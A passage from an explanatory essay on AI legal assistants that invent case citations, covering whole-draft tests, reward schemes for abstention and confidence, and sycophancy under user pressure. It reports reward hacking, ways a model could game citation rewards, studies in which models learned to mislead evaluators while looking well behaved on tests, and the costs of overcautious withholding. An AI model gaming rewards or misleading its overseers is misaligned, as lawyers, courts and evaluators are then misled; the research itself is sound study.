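The checking model also changed during the experiment, flagging 37% of citations as fabricated early on and about 50% later, although the mix of material was nearly the same. A firm that used such a checker to compare this year's assistant with last year's could mistake a change in the checker for a change in the assistant. Naboulsi did all the labelling, so the exact accuracy figures depend on one person's judgment.

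A checker should therefore report "not found" and list the databases it searched. It should call a citation false only when it has positive evidence, such as finding a shipping dispute on the page cited for *Orlin v. Pace*.

### A test on whole drafts

Each of these tests isolates one step, but an assistant writing a brief has to decide which points need authority, search for it, read what it finds, handle whatever the user supplied, and mark what remains open. It could do well on every test and still produce a bad draft. A better test would give it a complete job, with a file of facts, the client's notes, a case database and a request for a brief covering 20 legal points.

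The testers would prepare the file as follows:

1. Most points have good authority in the database. Some of it is famous and some obscure.
2. Several points have none. For some, experienced lawyers have searched and found no case that supports the point. For others the right case exists, but the testers have removed it from the database.
3. The client's notes contain false citations: an invented case, a real case with an altered quotation, and a real case that held the opposite. The testers repeat each one consistently, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the assistant can't find it just by comparing two versions.
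4. Software logs every document the assistant opens.

Removing a case from the database is a different test from asking for a case that never existed, because the assistant may remember the removed case correctly. Under the source-first rule, it should leave the case out of the brief, while an assistant that uses verification flags may include it and mark it as unverified. Testers have to set the instructions in advance, or they will penalise an assistant for following a different policy. They should also use recent decisions and keep the file private, since a model may have seen older opinions in training.

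Two lawyers who don't know which assistant wrote the draft would then check whether the source for each authority claim exists and supports the sentence. They would also compare the stated provenance with the log. If the assistant said it had opened a case that it hadn't, they would count that as a serious error, even if the case is real. They would record whether each mark was justified and what the assistant did with the false citations in the notes. An assistant that copies the invented case into the brief without comment has failed, even though the user supplied the case.

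The score has to penalise needless marks as well as errors; otherwise an assistant could get the best score by marking everything. In this invented example, 14 of the 20 points have authority and six don't. One assistant cites a case for every point and gets 12 right. A second writes the same citations but marks all of them, and a third marks only eight of them, six of which are wrong. A fourth cites nothing. The table counts k penalty units for each unmarked wrong citation, and one for each needless mark or authority needlessly left out.

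| Assistant | Wrong and unmarked | Needless marks or omissions | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| Marks everything | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Marks eight citations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Cites nothing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

At k = 10, marking everything scores best, and even citing nothing scores better than the selective assistant. That ranking is correct if the signer follows up every mark, but it changes if she has time for only six checks. With all 20 citations marked, six random checks find 2.4 of the eight errors on average and leave 5.6 in the brief. With eight marked, six checks find 4.5 on average and leave 3.5. The testers should therefore report one score for a signer with unlimited time and another for a signer with a fixed number of checks.

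The same comparison should include the crude strategies in the table, because a percentage means little without them. Naboulsi's 96% looked much less impressive once compared with the 88% that calling everything real would score.

One brief is also too small a sample. If an assistant gives at least 91% confidence to 100 citations and 90 of them are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%, which is too wide a range to show whether the assistant meets the threshold for k = 10. With 1,000 such citations the range narrows to about 88% to 92%, but testing that many would take dozens of drafts and many hours of lawyers' time. Software could save some of that time by doing the easy existence checks, as long as a person looks at everything it fails to find and a sample of what it matches.

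## Whether training causes invented citations and can prevent them

A model may cite the invented *Orlin v. Pace* because it can't tell a real case from a plausible fake. If that is the whole explanation, larger models and better access to case databases should solve most of the problem.

Another explanation is that developers have unintentionally trained the model to invent citations. If graders prefer answers with sources but rarely look the sources up, a fake case scores as well as a real one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A larger model trained the same way might still invent cases, only more convincingly. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, since a database doesn't change what the graders reward.

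### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models first make things up because they lack knowledge, and continue to because of how they are graded. They prove that a model trained only to predict text will make some errors even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Roughly, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Models can't reliably sort statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

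References fit this account less well. Other articles, web pages and CVs mention the same publication, so few references should appear only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Court decisions probably vary more than articles in how often they appear, because a landmark case appears in thousands of documents and a trial judge's ruling may appear in one.

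Post-training could fix these errors by teaching the model to abstain, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the tests can affect a model that never trained on them.

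In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tested a simple fix, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the fix cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, including the credit for abstaining, and the fix improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the fix, though, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points. They would have done better by never answering, so telling them about the penalty evidently didn't make them cautious enough.

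This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour models that guess. It doesn't show that a particular reward taught a model to invent sources.

### What happened when Naboulsi asked for sources

In a November 2026 study, Naboulsi tried to separate the two explanations, after publicly registering the predictions and methods. The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions had well-known sources, 100 had real but rarely cited ones, and 100 had no correct source because they asked about something that doesn't exist.

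Naboulsi tested two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, all open models that anyone can download. They have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Naboulsi tested each model at four stages of training, which made 12 versions, or checkpoints. The base checkpoint had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned from worked examples, the third had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the fourth was the released model.

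Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
3. The question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
4. The question with a request for a thorough answer about as long as the second prompt would produce, without any mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation. Among post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the estimated rate of fabricated answers from 34% to 74%. Among base checkpoints, the rate fell from 9% to 1%. The third prompt cut the share of all answers with any citation from 68% to 32%, which would have removed some real citations as well as false ones.

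Base checkpoints hardly cite anything, so their low rate isn't a sign of honesty. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the released version. The fall also didn't occur in every base checkpoint. Among three checkpoints that Naboulsi added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 48% to 72% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. Adding the three checkpoints barely changed the rise among post-trained checkpoints.

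The fourth prompt tests whether the request for citations worked only by making answers longer. It produced fabricated citations in about 45% of post-trained answers, 28 percentage points less than the request for citations did. The automated checker had accepted many fakes as real, so Naboulsi rechecked thousands of citations. Without that correction, the difference is 13 points, which is still large. Length therefore doesn't explain the result, but the number of citations explains part of it. An answer with more citations has more chances to contain a false one, and the effect of the request shrinks considerably when the analysis holds the number of citations constant.

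Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected the rewards in post-training to raise fabrication most on questions about obscure sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. If ignorance were the only cause, a model should respond the same way to questions about obscure and nonexistent sources, since it can't recall one any better than the other. Fabrication on questions about obscure sources rose from 5% in base checkpoints to 57% in the released ones, but it rose about as steeply on questions about famous sources. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15, it had an 83% chance, and the result pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

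The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the reward explanation, because most of it had already appeared once the models had learned from worked examples, before any stage that compares or scores answers. A model can learn from examples alone that good answers contain citations. However, somebody chose those examples, perhaps because they looked well sourced.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would favour the models that fabricate more. The grader was a simple program that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were properly formatted. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu models, then tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base version and one from the released version. It scored the released version higher in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell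 to 52%, barely better than chance. The higher scores came from the number of citations, and realistic author names and journal titles added almost nothing.

This shows how a reward could encourage invented citations, but not that any developer used such a reward. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the same results could also come from post-trained models following instructions. A model that can't look anything up may invent sources because the user asked for some. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

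The study included no commercial models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. Still, when Mr Haddad asks for an eviction answer "with strong cases", he is making the kind of request that more than doubled fabrication in the study.

### Rewarding abstention

Most proposed remedies use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

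The middle score matters because training compares answers. Suppose the model writes two answers about late rent, one citing a fake case and one saying it knows of no case that fits. If everything except a right answer scores −1, the two are equal and training favors neither. If the admission scores 0 instead, the model becomes more likely to abstain. If a third answer cites a real case that fits, it scores higher still, which discourages needless abstention.

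The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on factual questions with retrieved documents to read:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right answers score 1, everything else −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining scores 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

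Giving abstention a neutral score halved the errors compared with training on right and wrong answers alone, but lowered the share of right answers by about four points. Rewarding abstention removed a few more errors but lowered that share by another six points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced right answers less in larger models.

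Teaching a model to abstain by example can have worse side effects than teaching it with rewards. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on questions it couldn't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct response. On a test of school mathematics, that version declined to answer 91% of the problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The version trained with rewards declined only 3%. An assistant trained by example might leave gaps in a brief where it knew a good case.

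A crude grader can also teach a model to abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a language model to judge answers, the trained model was wrong on only 3.6% of questions but right on almost none, because it had learned to abstain nearly every time. An assistant could learn to do the same if its developer treated every failed database lookup as an invented case, since lookups also miss real ones.

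### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead ask for a probability with each answer and reward the model for accurate probabilities. Wei and colleagues compare their own method with one by Damani and colleagues, in which the reward is y − (c − y)². Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a case and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is 0.36. If it states 95%, its expected reward falls to about 0.24, because the penalty for a wrong answer is much larger. The expected reward is always highest when the stated confidence matches the true probability, and it then equals the square of that probability.

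Under that formula, even a wild guess is worth making if abstaining scores zero, because the square of a probability is never negative. The assistant would still cite *Orlin*, with "10% confident" beside it. This helps a lawyer who can see the number, but somebody still has to decide when a low number should keep a case out of the brief.

Jev, the decision model that chose a wrong holding least often in Demir's test, learned its probabilities from outcomes in a similar way. Its confidence sometimes stayed high even when it had no relevant information. Demir also cites other studies in which the calibration of decision models shifted with the wording of the question, so a lawyer who rephrases her question might get a different level of confidence for the same case.

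### Rewarding citations that pass a check

Developers can also build the existence check and the support check into the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one for a model that writes long, sourced research answers:

1. Software calculates what share of the cited sources are among the documents the model retrieved.
2. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim with citations, a judge model reads the cited passages together. It gives 1 point if they fully support the claim, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
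4. For each claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. The claim scores 1 if it didn't and 0 if it did.
5. The judge also checks whether the cited passages are relevant to the claim.

If a brief cites five cases and the assistant retrieved four of them, the brief scores 0.8 on the first step. An invented case lowers that score however real it looks, whereas Naboulsi's surface grader would have counted the fifth case in the brief's favour.

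*ATTRICITE* (2026) goes further and prevents the model from choosing a source it hasn't retrieved. The researchers show a small model, Qwen3-4B, a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing. The model has five actions to search and read, then must select one of the papers it found. The researchers reward it for choosing the paper cited in the original passage, and they exclude the paper containing that passage from the search results so that the model can't copy its bibliography. The model can't invent a paper under this setup, but it can still choose one that doesn't support the claim.

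### Rewarding honest reports of shortcuts

The assistant could also report afterwards what it skipped. After drafting the tenant's brief, it might add that it cited *Orlin* from memory and read only a search summary of *Dunmore*. OpenAI researchers tried a method like this in late 2025, which they called "confessions". They trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with an account of where it had fallen short, and rewarded that account only for honesty.

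The report and the brief must be rewarded separately, because if admitting a shortcut lowered the brief's score, training would teach the model to hide its shortcuts. The method suits citations because software can check much of the report against a log of the documents the assistant opened. It works less well for misreadings, since a model that honestly misunderstood *Dunmore* would have no shortcut to report.

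### A reward table for a brief

For a brief, the reward has to cover marked citations as well as plain ones and gaps. The rewards in the table below are illustrative, and a citation is right if the case exists and supports the point. The last three columns give the expected reward when the model has a 30%, 60% or 97% chance of being right.

| What the assistant does | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | At 30% | At 60% | At 97% |
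|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the case without a mark | 1 | −9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.70 |
| Cites it with a verification flag | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Reports that it has no authority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to leave a gap at 30%, flag the case at 60% and cite it plainly at 97%. The model should switch from gaps to flags at 50%, and from flags to plain citations at about 94%. If the penalty for a wrong plain citation were only 1, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a plain citation at 60% would have an expected reward of 0.2, twice that of a flagged one. That penalty may be reasonable for trivia, but it is much too low for a court filing.

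The appropriate penalty for a wrong answer varies between users, as does the threshold for marking a citation. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can learn to adjust to it. A law firm could then ask for more caution in a brief than in a list of research ideas.

### How a model could game these rewards

A model trained on this table could learn to cite only famous cases. Suppose the tenant's brief needs authority that six months of late payments are enough. The model has found an obscure case on exactly that point and is 95% sure of it, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. It could instead write that courts enforce leases according to their terms and cite a landmark case with 99% confidence, for an expected reward of 0.9. That citation would be sound, but it would not help the tenant. Rewarding accurate confidence has the same weakness, because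 easy claims score higher.

To counter this, the developer should set the list of legal points before the model starts writing, and give no credit for a point the model weakens. Tripling both the reward and the penalty for the case on the exact point would raise its expected reward to 1.5 without making careless citation more attractive. Another approach is to reward only the case that a court or an experienced lawyer cited, much as *ATTRICITE* does with scientific papers, but that would punish the model for finding a different case that is just as good.

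Flagging everything is easier to prevent. In the table, ten unflagged citations, each with a 97% chance of being right, have a total expected reward of 7, compared with 4.7 if they are flagged. The model therefore loses reward by flagging cases it has good reason to trust. The developer has to check that this still holds after changing the penalties, since a very high penalty for unflagged errors would make it sensible to flag every case. Similarly, if false reports of shortcuts carry no penalty, the model can report every possible shortcut, so the developer should penalise it for claiming not to have read a case that the log shows it opened.

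Real but irrelevant sources are the hardest to deal with, because they pass the existence check and only a grader that understands the law can reject them. Such a grader still makes mistakes, and training rewards the citations it wrongly accepts. Suppose it accepts 15% of irrelevant citations, about the rate at which the models in Demir and Canbaz's test accepted claims that the decision didn't address. If the model makes eight attempts at a point and each cites a different irrelevant case, there is about a 73% chance that the grader accepts at least one, assuming its mistakes are independent. That attempt gets the highest score, and training then makes the model more likely to write others like it.

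*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes models trained to review and defend scientific papers, with a penalty for "citation stuffing" when an answer has more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages a model from citing the same source repeatedly, but a brief that cites 40 irrelevant cases once each has a ratio of 1 and would not be penalized. The scoring in *DR Tulu* seems to have a similar gap. The grader reads all the passages for a claim together, so it could miss three useless cases cited alongside a good one. It would be safer to grade each citation separately and give no credit for extras.

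The developer also needs a check that the model hasn't trained against, such as lawyers reading a random sample of drafts or a different judge model used only for testing. Naboulsi describes two experiments that show why. In one, by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained them to. In the other, Anthropic researchers trained a model in 80 environments they knew it could exploit. Its reward-seeking spread well beyond those environments, but it looked as well behaved as before on many of Anthropic's standard tests.

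### How close the tests come to legal drafting

None of these training experiments involved a legal brief. Wei and colleagues tested short factual answers, and the *DR Tulu* and *ATTRICITE* rewards are for research answers and scientific papers. A brief is harder because the model has to decide which points need authority and has to argue for one side, which gives it a reason to read cases in that side's favor.

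Demir's small model, which learned to match Jev's probabilities, is the closest legal example. Demir trained it on 10,000 passages from court opinions in about 90 minutes on a single graphics card, so a law firm could afford to try the same thing. But the model only chooses among holdings that someone else has written. It could check a citation in a finished draft, but its results are weak evidence of whether similar training would improve drafting.

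A direct test would give two copies of the same base model identical post-training except for the reward. One copy would be rewarded for answers that look well sourced, and the other only for citations that pass both an existence check and a support check. Researchers would then run both copies through the whole-draft test outlined earlier. If the first copy invented more cases, that would be evidence about the effect of rewards, which Naboulsi's study couldn't provide. The comparison would also show how many useful citations the stricter reward eliminated along with the false ones.

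## Whether careful behaviour survives user pressure, and what it costs

An assistant that leaves gaps in a document when tested without pressure may still fill them for a lawyer who is running late and keeps asking. She can push in several ways, some of which give the assistant a good reason to change its behaviour.

| What the user does | What it can reasonably change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
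| Says the filing is due in an hour | Which points the assistant works on first | Which citations somebody has checked |
| Asks for more citations | How widely the assistant searches | Whether a case supports the point |
| Insists that a case exists | Whether the assistant searches again | What the search finds |
| Says a colleague has already checked | What the mark says and whom it names | Whether the assistant has opened the source |
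| Orders the assistant to remove the marks | How the draft looks | Which citations remain unchecked |

A user's insistence that a case exists is evidence that it does. If the tenant's lawyer insists that she cited *Orlin v. Pace* last year, the database may lack the case or list it under another spelling. The assistant should search again and ask to see the old brief. If it learns nothing new, it should not start treating the case as real.

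### How often models give way

Alrajeh's test on European and Saudi data protection law included a mild form of this pressure in questions that paired an article with the wrong subject. One asked whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs reporting a data breach to the regulator, when that article gives people the right to move their data between services. The three models accepted the wrong pairing in 19.2% of 52 responses and correctly rejected it in 63.5%. They were right on 57.7% of the questions whose pairing was correct, so they weren't agreeing with everything. Still, if errors are independent, a model that accepts 19% of wrong citations has about a 65% chance of confirming at least one when a user brings it five.

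Each of those questions stood alone, but a user who insists usually does so over several messages. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. In about 15% of cases a model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In about 44% it gave up a wrong answer for a right one, so a developer shouldn't train a model never to change its answer. Models gave up right answers at the highest rate when the rebuttal came with a citation. The models are old and neither subject is law, but a lawyer who insists that a case exists will often have a citation to offer.

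Models can also produce unfounded arguments when the user isn't pressuring them. Demir cites a 2025 test in which Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked models for legal arguments based on precedent and told them to stop if no factual basis existed. Most produced arguments anyway. A demand for three cases adds to that tendency, since just asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones in Naboulsi's study.

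An instruction to stop may be hard to enforce because a model that obeys it delivers no work. A model told to report problems can still deliver its work, so "list every source you could not open" might succeed where "write nothing without authority" fails. The first wording would also cover an opinion that a database lists but can't display, which an assistant might otherwise describe from a search summary. A firm could test both wordings on its own files in an afternoon.

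None of these three studies covers a deadline, a colleague's supposed check or an order to remove marks. Researchers could add these pressures to the test on whole drafts by sending follow-up messages after the assistant's first answer. The simulated user should be right in about half of the conversations. Otherwise the best score would go to an assistant that rejects every correction, even when the lawyer has found the case it missed.

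### What OpenAI lets a user override

OpenAI publishes the rules it trains its models to follow. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), each instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root rules are fixed, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them for a particular product or group of users.
3. Developer instructions come from a business that builds its own product on the model.
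4. User instructions come from the person using it. OpenAI also puts some of its own defaults at this level, which a user can override only explicitly.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

The rules against lying and sycophancy are user-level defaults. The rule against lying covers misleading the user, the developer or a third party, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The rule against sycophancy requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants something else has to ask for it openly.

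OpenAI has updated the document several times since then. On 29 October 2026 it published a version built around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that users can still explicitly override user-level principles and that guidelines still give way to context. The new text defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), and "does" covers a claim to have checked a citation.

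Most of the pressure a lawyer can apply, such as "It's due in an hour" or "I need three cases", is not an instruction to lie. An assistant that responds by inventing a case has broken these rules. The rules do allow fiction that the user openly requests. OpenAI's example is a satirical news article with invented government statistics, which is acceptable because the user doesn't expect them to be true.

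An explicit order to deceive the court is a harder case. Suppose the lawyer writes, "I know *Orlin* is fake, but cite it anyway." An explicit instruction overrides the default against lying if that default is read alone. But OpenAI described root rules in 2025 as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could violate laws. According to Mowshowitz, the new version puts more emphasis on applicable laws. Knowingly citing a fake case to a judge probably falls under that prohibition. OpenAI also warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. It would be simpler if the person who benefits from a lie to a third party could not waive the rule against it.

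The levels also give law firms a way to resist pressure from their own staff. A firm that builds a drafting tool on an OpenAI model can use a developer instruction to require a mark on every unchecked authority, and an associate can't switch that requirement off. Text inside an uploaded document has no authority by default. If a memo contains the line "all citations verified, do not flag", the assistant should treat it as a claim somebody has made.

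The assistant should also not carry a request for an unmarked draft over to later drafts by default. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new version of the Model Spec, a model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one. If the lawyer asks only for a clean copy on Monday, the assistant should mark Tuesday's draft as usual.

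Models don't always follow published rules. On OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those models are older than the October version, and the tests cover everything from tone to safety, so the figures don't measure how often a model lies about a citation. Still, because compliance was incomplete, a firm can't rely on a published rule without testing the model.

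### Removing a mark and claiming a check

A lawyer may want a draft without bracketed marks so that she can check it against the page limit, send it to a client or read the argument without interruptions. She will also need a clean copy to file. An assistant that refused to remove the marks would get in the way of ordinary work, and she could delete them herself in a few minutes.

Removing the marks at the lawyer's request doesn't deceive her, because she has seen them, but it could deceive a partner who receives only the clean copy. The assistant should therefore produce the copy and list the unchecked citations in its message to her, so that she can forward the list or keep it. The October version of the Model Spec supports keeping the list out of the document. KIberblick explains that, under this version, information that belongs in a private answer may be out of place in an email or a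 document, and gives the example of a draft to colleagues that must not reveal the user's pregnancy. Similarly, the lawyer needs to know the doubts about her case, but including them in the brief would help her opponent.

Suppose the lawyer also asks the assistant to add a line saying that "counsel has verified every authority". If she has verified them, the line is true, and the assistant can draft it as it would the rest of the brief. If the assistant has just told her that it can't find *Orlin*, and *Orlin* is still in the text, it should decline and point to the case. If it doesn't know whether she has checked, it can draft the line with blanks for the name and date, and tell her to sign only when the line is true.

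An assistant could make a much less obvious false claim of this kind, without being asked to lie, by replacing a [verify] mark with a database's name while "tidying up". Deleting the mark would only withhold information, whereas adding the name falsely implies that the assistant checked the case in that database. Software should therefore add the name only when the log shows that the assistant opened the case there.

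When the user says that a colleague has checked a citation, the assistant can record that as the user's report. It might change "not checked" to "checked by A. Lee, according to counsel, 4:25 pm; not opened here". It should also ask what Lee checked, because the lawyers in *Pennantia* confirmed that their cases were real without checking the quotations. An auditor's assistant needs to do the same. If a manager says that the team has compared all 25 delivery notes but the file holds only 22, the assistant can record the manager's statement and list the three missing notes.

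### An hour before the deadline

Suppose it is four o'clock and Ms Reyes's lawyer must file a brief by five. The lawyer asks the assistant for three cases holding that a landlord who keeps accepting late rent gives up the right to evict for it. The assistant opens *Dunmore v. Vance* in a database and finds that it supports the point. It suggests two more from memory. The database lists *Teller v. Brandt* but doesn't have the opinion, and a search for *Orlin v. Pace* finds nothing. All three cases are invented for this example.

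| View | What the assistant tells her | What it delivers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer checks | "Here are three cases. I can make mistakes, so please check them." | A paragraph citing all three, with no marks | She checks *Dunmore*, runs out of time and files *Orlin* |
| The assistant marks unchecked claims | "I have read *Dunmore*. I couldn't open *Teller*, and I found no record of *Orlin*." | A paragraph citing all three, with marks on two | She deletes the marks at 4:58 |
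| The assistant cites only what it has opened | "I can confirm one case. My searches found no others." | A paragraph that relies on *Dunmore* | *Teller* was sound and would have helped |
| A professional reviews it first | "Please read *Dunmore* before you file. I'll finalise the brief once you have." | A draft for review | The firm requires a second lawyer, and nobody is free |

The most cautious view is less of a burden for her here than it would be for a tenant, because as a lawyer she can do the professional review herself. A firm that insists on a second reader would need to allow an exception for emergencies or routinely start earlier.

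With so little time, the best answer combines a draft that relies only on *Dunmore* with a short message about the other two:

> I found one case that supports this, *Dunmore v. Vance*. The passage is on page 91, and I've linked it. I also remember *Teller v. Brandt* and *Orlin v. Pace*, but I couldn't open the first and found no record of the second, so neither is in the draft. If you have Westlaw, I suggest looking up *Teller* first.

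She may well push back, perhaps by saying that the judge likes to see several authorities. The assistant can then run one more search, for later decisions that cite *Dunmore*, and report what it finds. If it finds none, it can strengthen the paragraph by explaining why the reasoning in *Dunmore* fits Ms Reyes's payments. That explanation is more likely to persuade a judge than two extra case names.

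Next she insists that *Orlin* is real, because she cited it last year. The assistant asks for the old brief, and she uploads it. The case cited there is *Orland v. Pace*, from 2011. The assistant finds the opinion, reads it and confirms that it helps. She now has a second good case because she gave the assistant a document it could check. If she had only repeated the name more firmly, the assistant should not have changed its answer.

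At 4:40 she says that an associate has looked at *Teller*. The assistant asks whether he read the opinion or only found it in a search. He only found it, so the assistant leaves the case out. At 4:50 she asks for a clean copy. The assistant sends it immediately and tells her that both cited cases have been opened but that she still needs to run them through a citator. If she needs more time, she can ask the court for an extension, which the judge in the Rajan case pointed out was available to him.

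### How small risks add up over a filing

Even when an assistant is nearly always right, it is worth arguing over a single case, because one false citation can discredit a whole brief and a brief contains many citations. If each of 20 citations independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About a third of such briefs would contain at least one bad citation.

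| Chance that each citation is sound | All 5 are sound | All 20 are sound | All 40 are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |

A lawyer filing 20 citations needs each one to be about 99.7% reliable to have a 95% chance that none are bad. Her own checks can provide some of that reliability. If 98% of the assistant's citations are good and she catches four in five of the bad ones, the error rate falls to 0.4% per citation, and the chance of a clean filing rises from 67% to 92%.

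Real errors are not independent. A model's error about one doctrine may make several citations wrong while the rest of the brief is fine. When errors cluster like this, more filings are error-free than the table indicates, but the bad ones contain more errors. The average number of errors per filing stays the same, at 0.4 for a brief with 20 citations and 98% accuracy per citation.

Padding a brief under pressure is riskier than the table suggests, because the added cases are usually the doubtful ones. Suppose *Dunmore* is 98% likely to be sound, *Teller* 80% and *Orlin* 30%. The chance that all three are sound is about 24%. Adding the two cases the lawyer asked for would turn a paragraph that is almost certainly safe into one that probably contains an error.

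### What caution costs the user

Careful behaviour takes time, and how much it adds depends on what the lawyer would have done otherwise. In an invented example, an assistant saves a lawyer three hours of drafting on a brief with 20 citations. Checking each citation takes her eight minutes, or two hours and 40 minutes in total, so she gains only 20 minutes. If the assistant links each citation to the right passage and halves the checking time, she gains an hour and 40 minutes. These figures probably understate the benefit, since a lawyer who drafts a brief alone also has to read her cases.

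The closest measurement comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. On most of the tasks, productivity rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used Vincent AI turned in about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while those who used o1-preview turned in somewhat more. But the students did not risk a court fine, and they probably checked their work less than a filing requires. The study is good evidence that AI speeds up legal work, but weaker evidence of how much time it still saves after a full check.

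Demir's results from pairing two models suggest that a second opinion on 20 citations would add about two lookups and prevent almost two wrong citations. At ten minutes a lookup, a lawyer would spend 20 minutes to avoid two errors that could each cost thousands of dollars. In practice, each lookup would prevent fewer errors, because Demir had removed the right answer from nearly a third of his items, and most briefs have a smaller share of points without authority.

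The harm from withholding a lead is harder to measure, because the lawyer never learns what she missed. *Teller* might have been the best case in the state. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning in the new Model Spec that a model that decides for itself what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". An assistant that keeps a promising case from a competent lawyer comes close to that. It can avoid most of the problem by mentioning *Teller* outside the draft.

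Users may also leave for a less careful tool, and developers pay attention to what annoys users. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In January, OpenAI had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on some settings because users preferred faster answers. Both changes may have been improvements for everyday questions. A general warning to consult a lawyer isn't worth keeping if it only distracts from a specific warning about *Orlin*. But a developer that measures satisfaction across all conversations could cut useful warnings along with useless ones, since few of those conversations produce work that a judge will read.

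Making an AI tool more careful can reduce false citations overall even if some users leave, which weakens the case against caution. Suppose everyone uses a tool that leaves a false citation in 30% of briefs, and its developer cuts the rate to 10% by making it more careful. If a quarter of users then move to a rival with a 30% rate, the overall rate is 15%, half of what it was. Even if everyone moved to that rival, the rate would only return to 30%. Caution does harm overall only if the people who leave switch to something worse than the original tool. If the rival's rate were 50%, half of the users would have to leave to cancel the gain.

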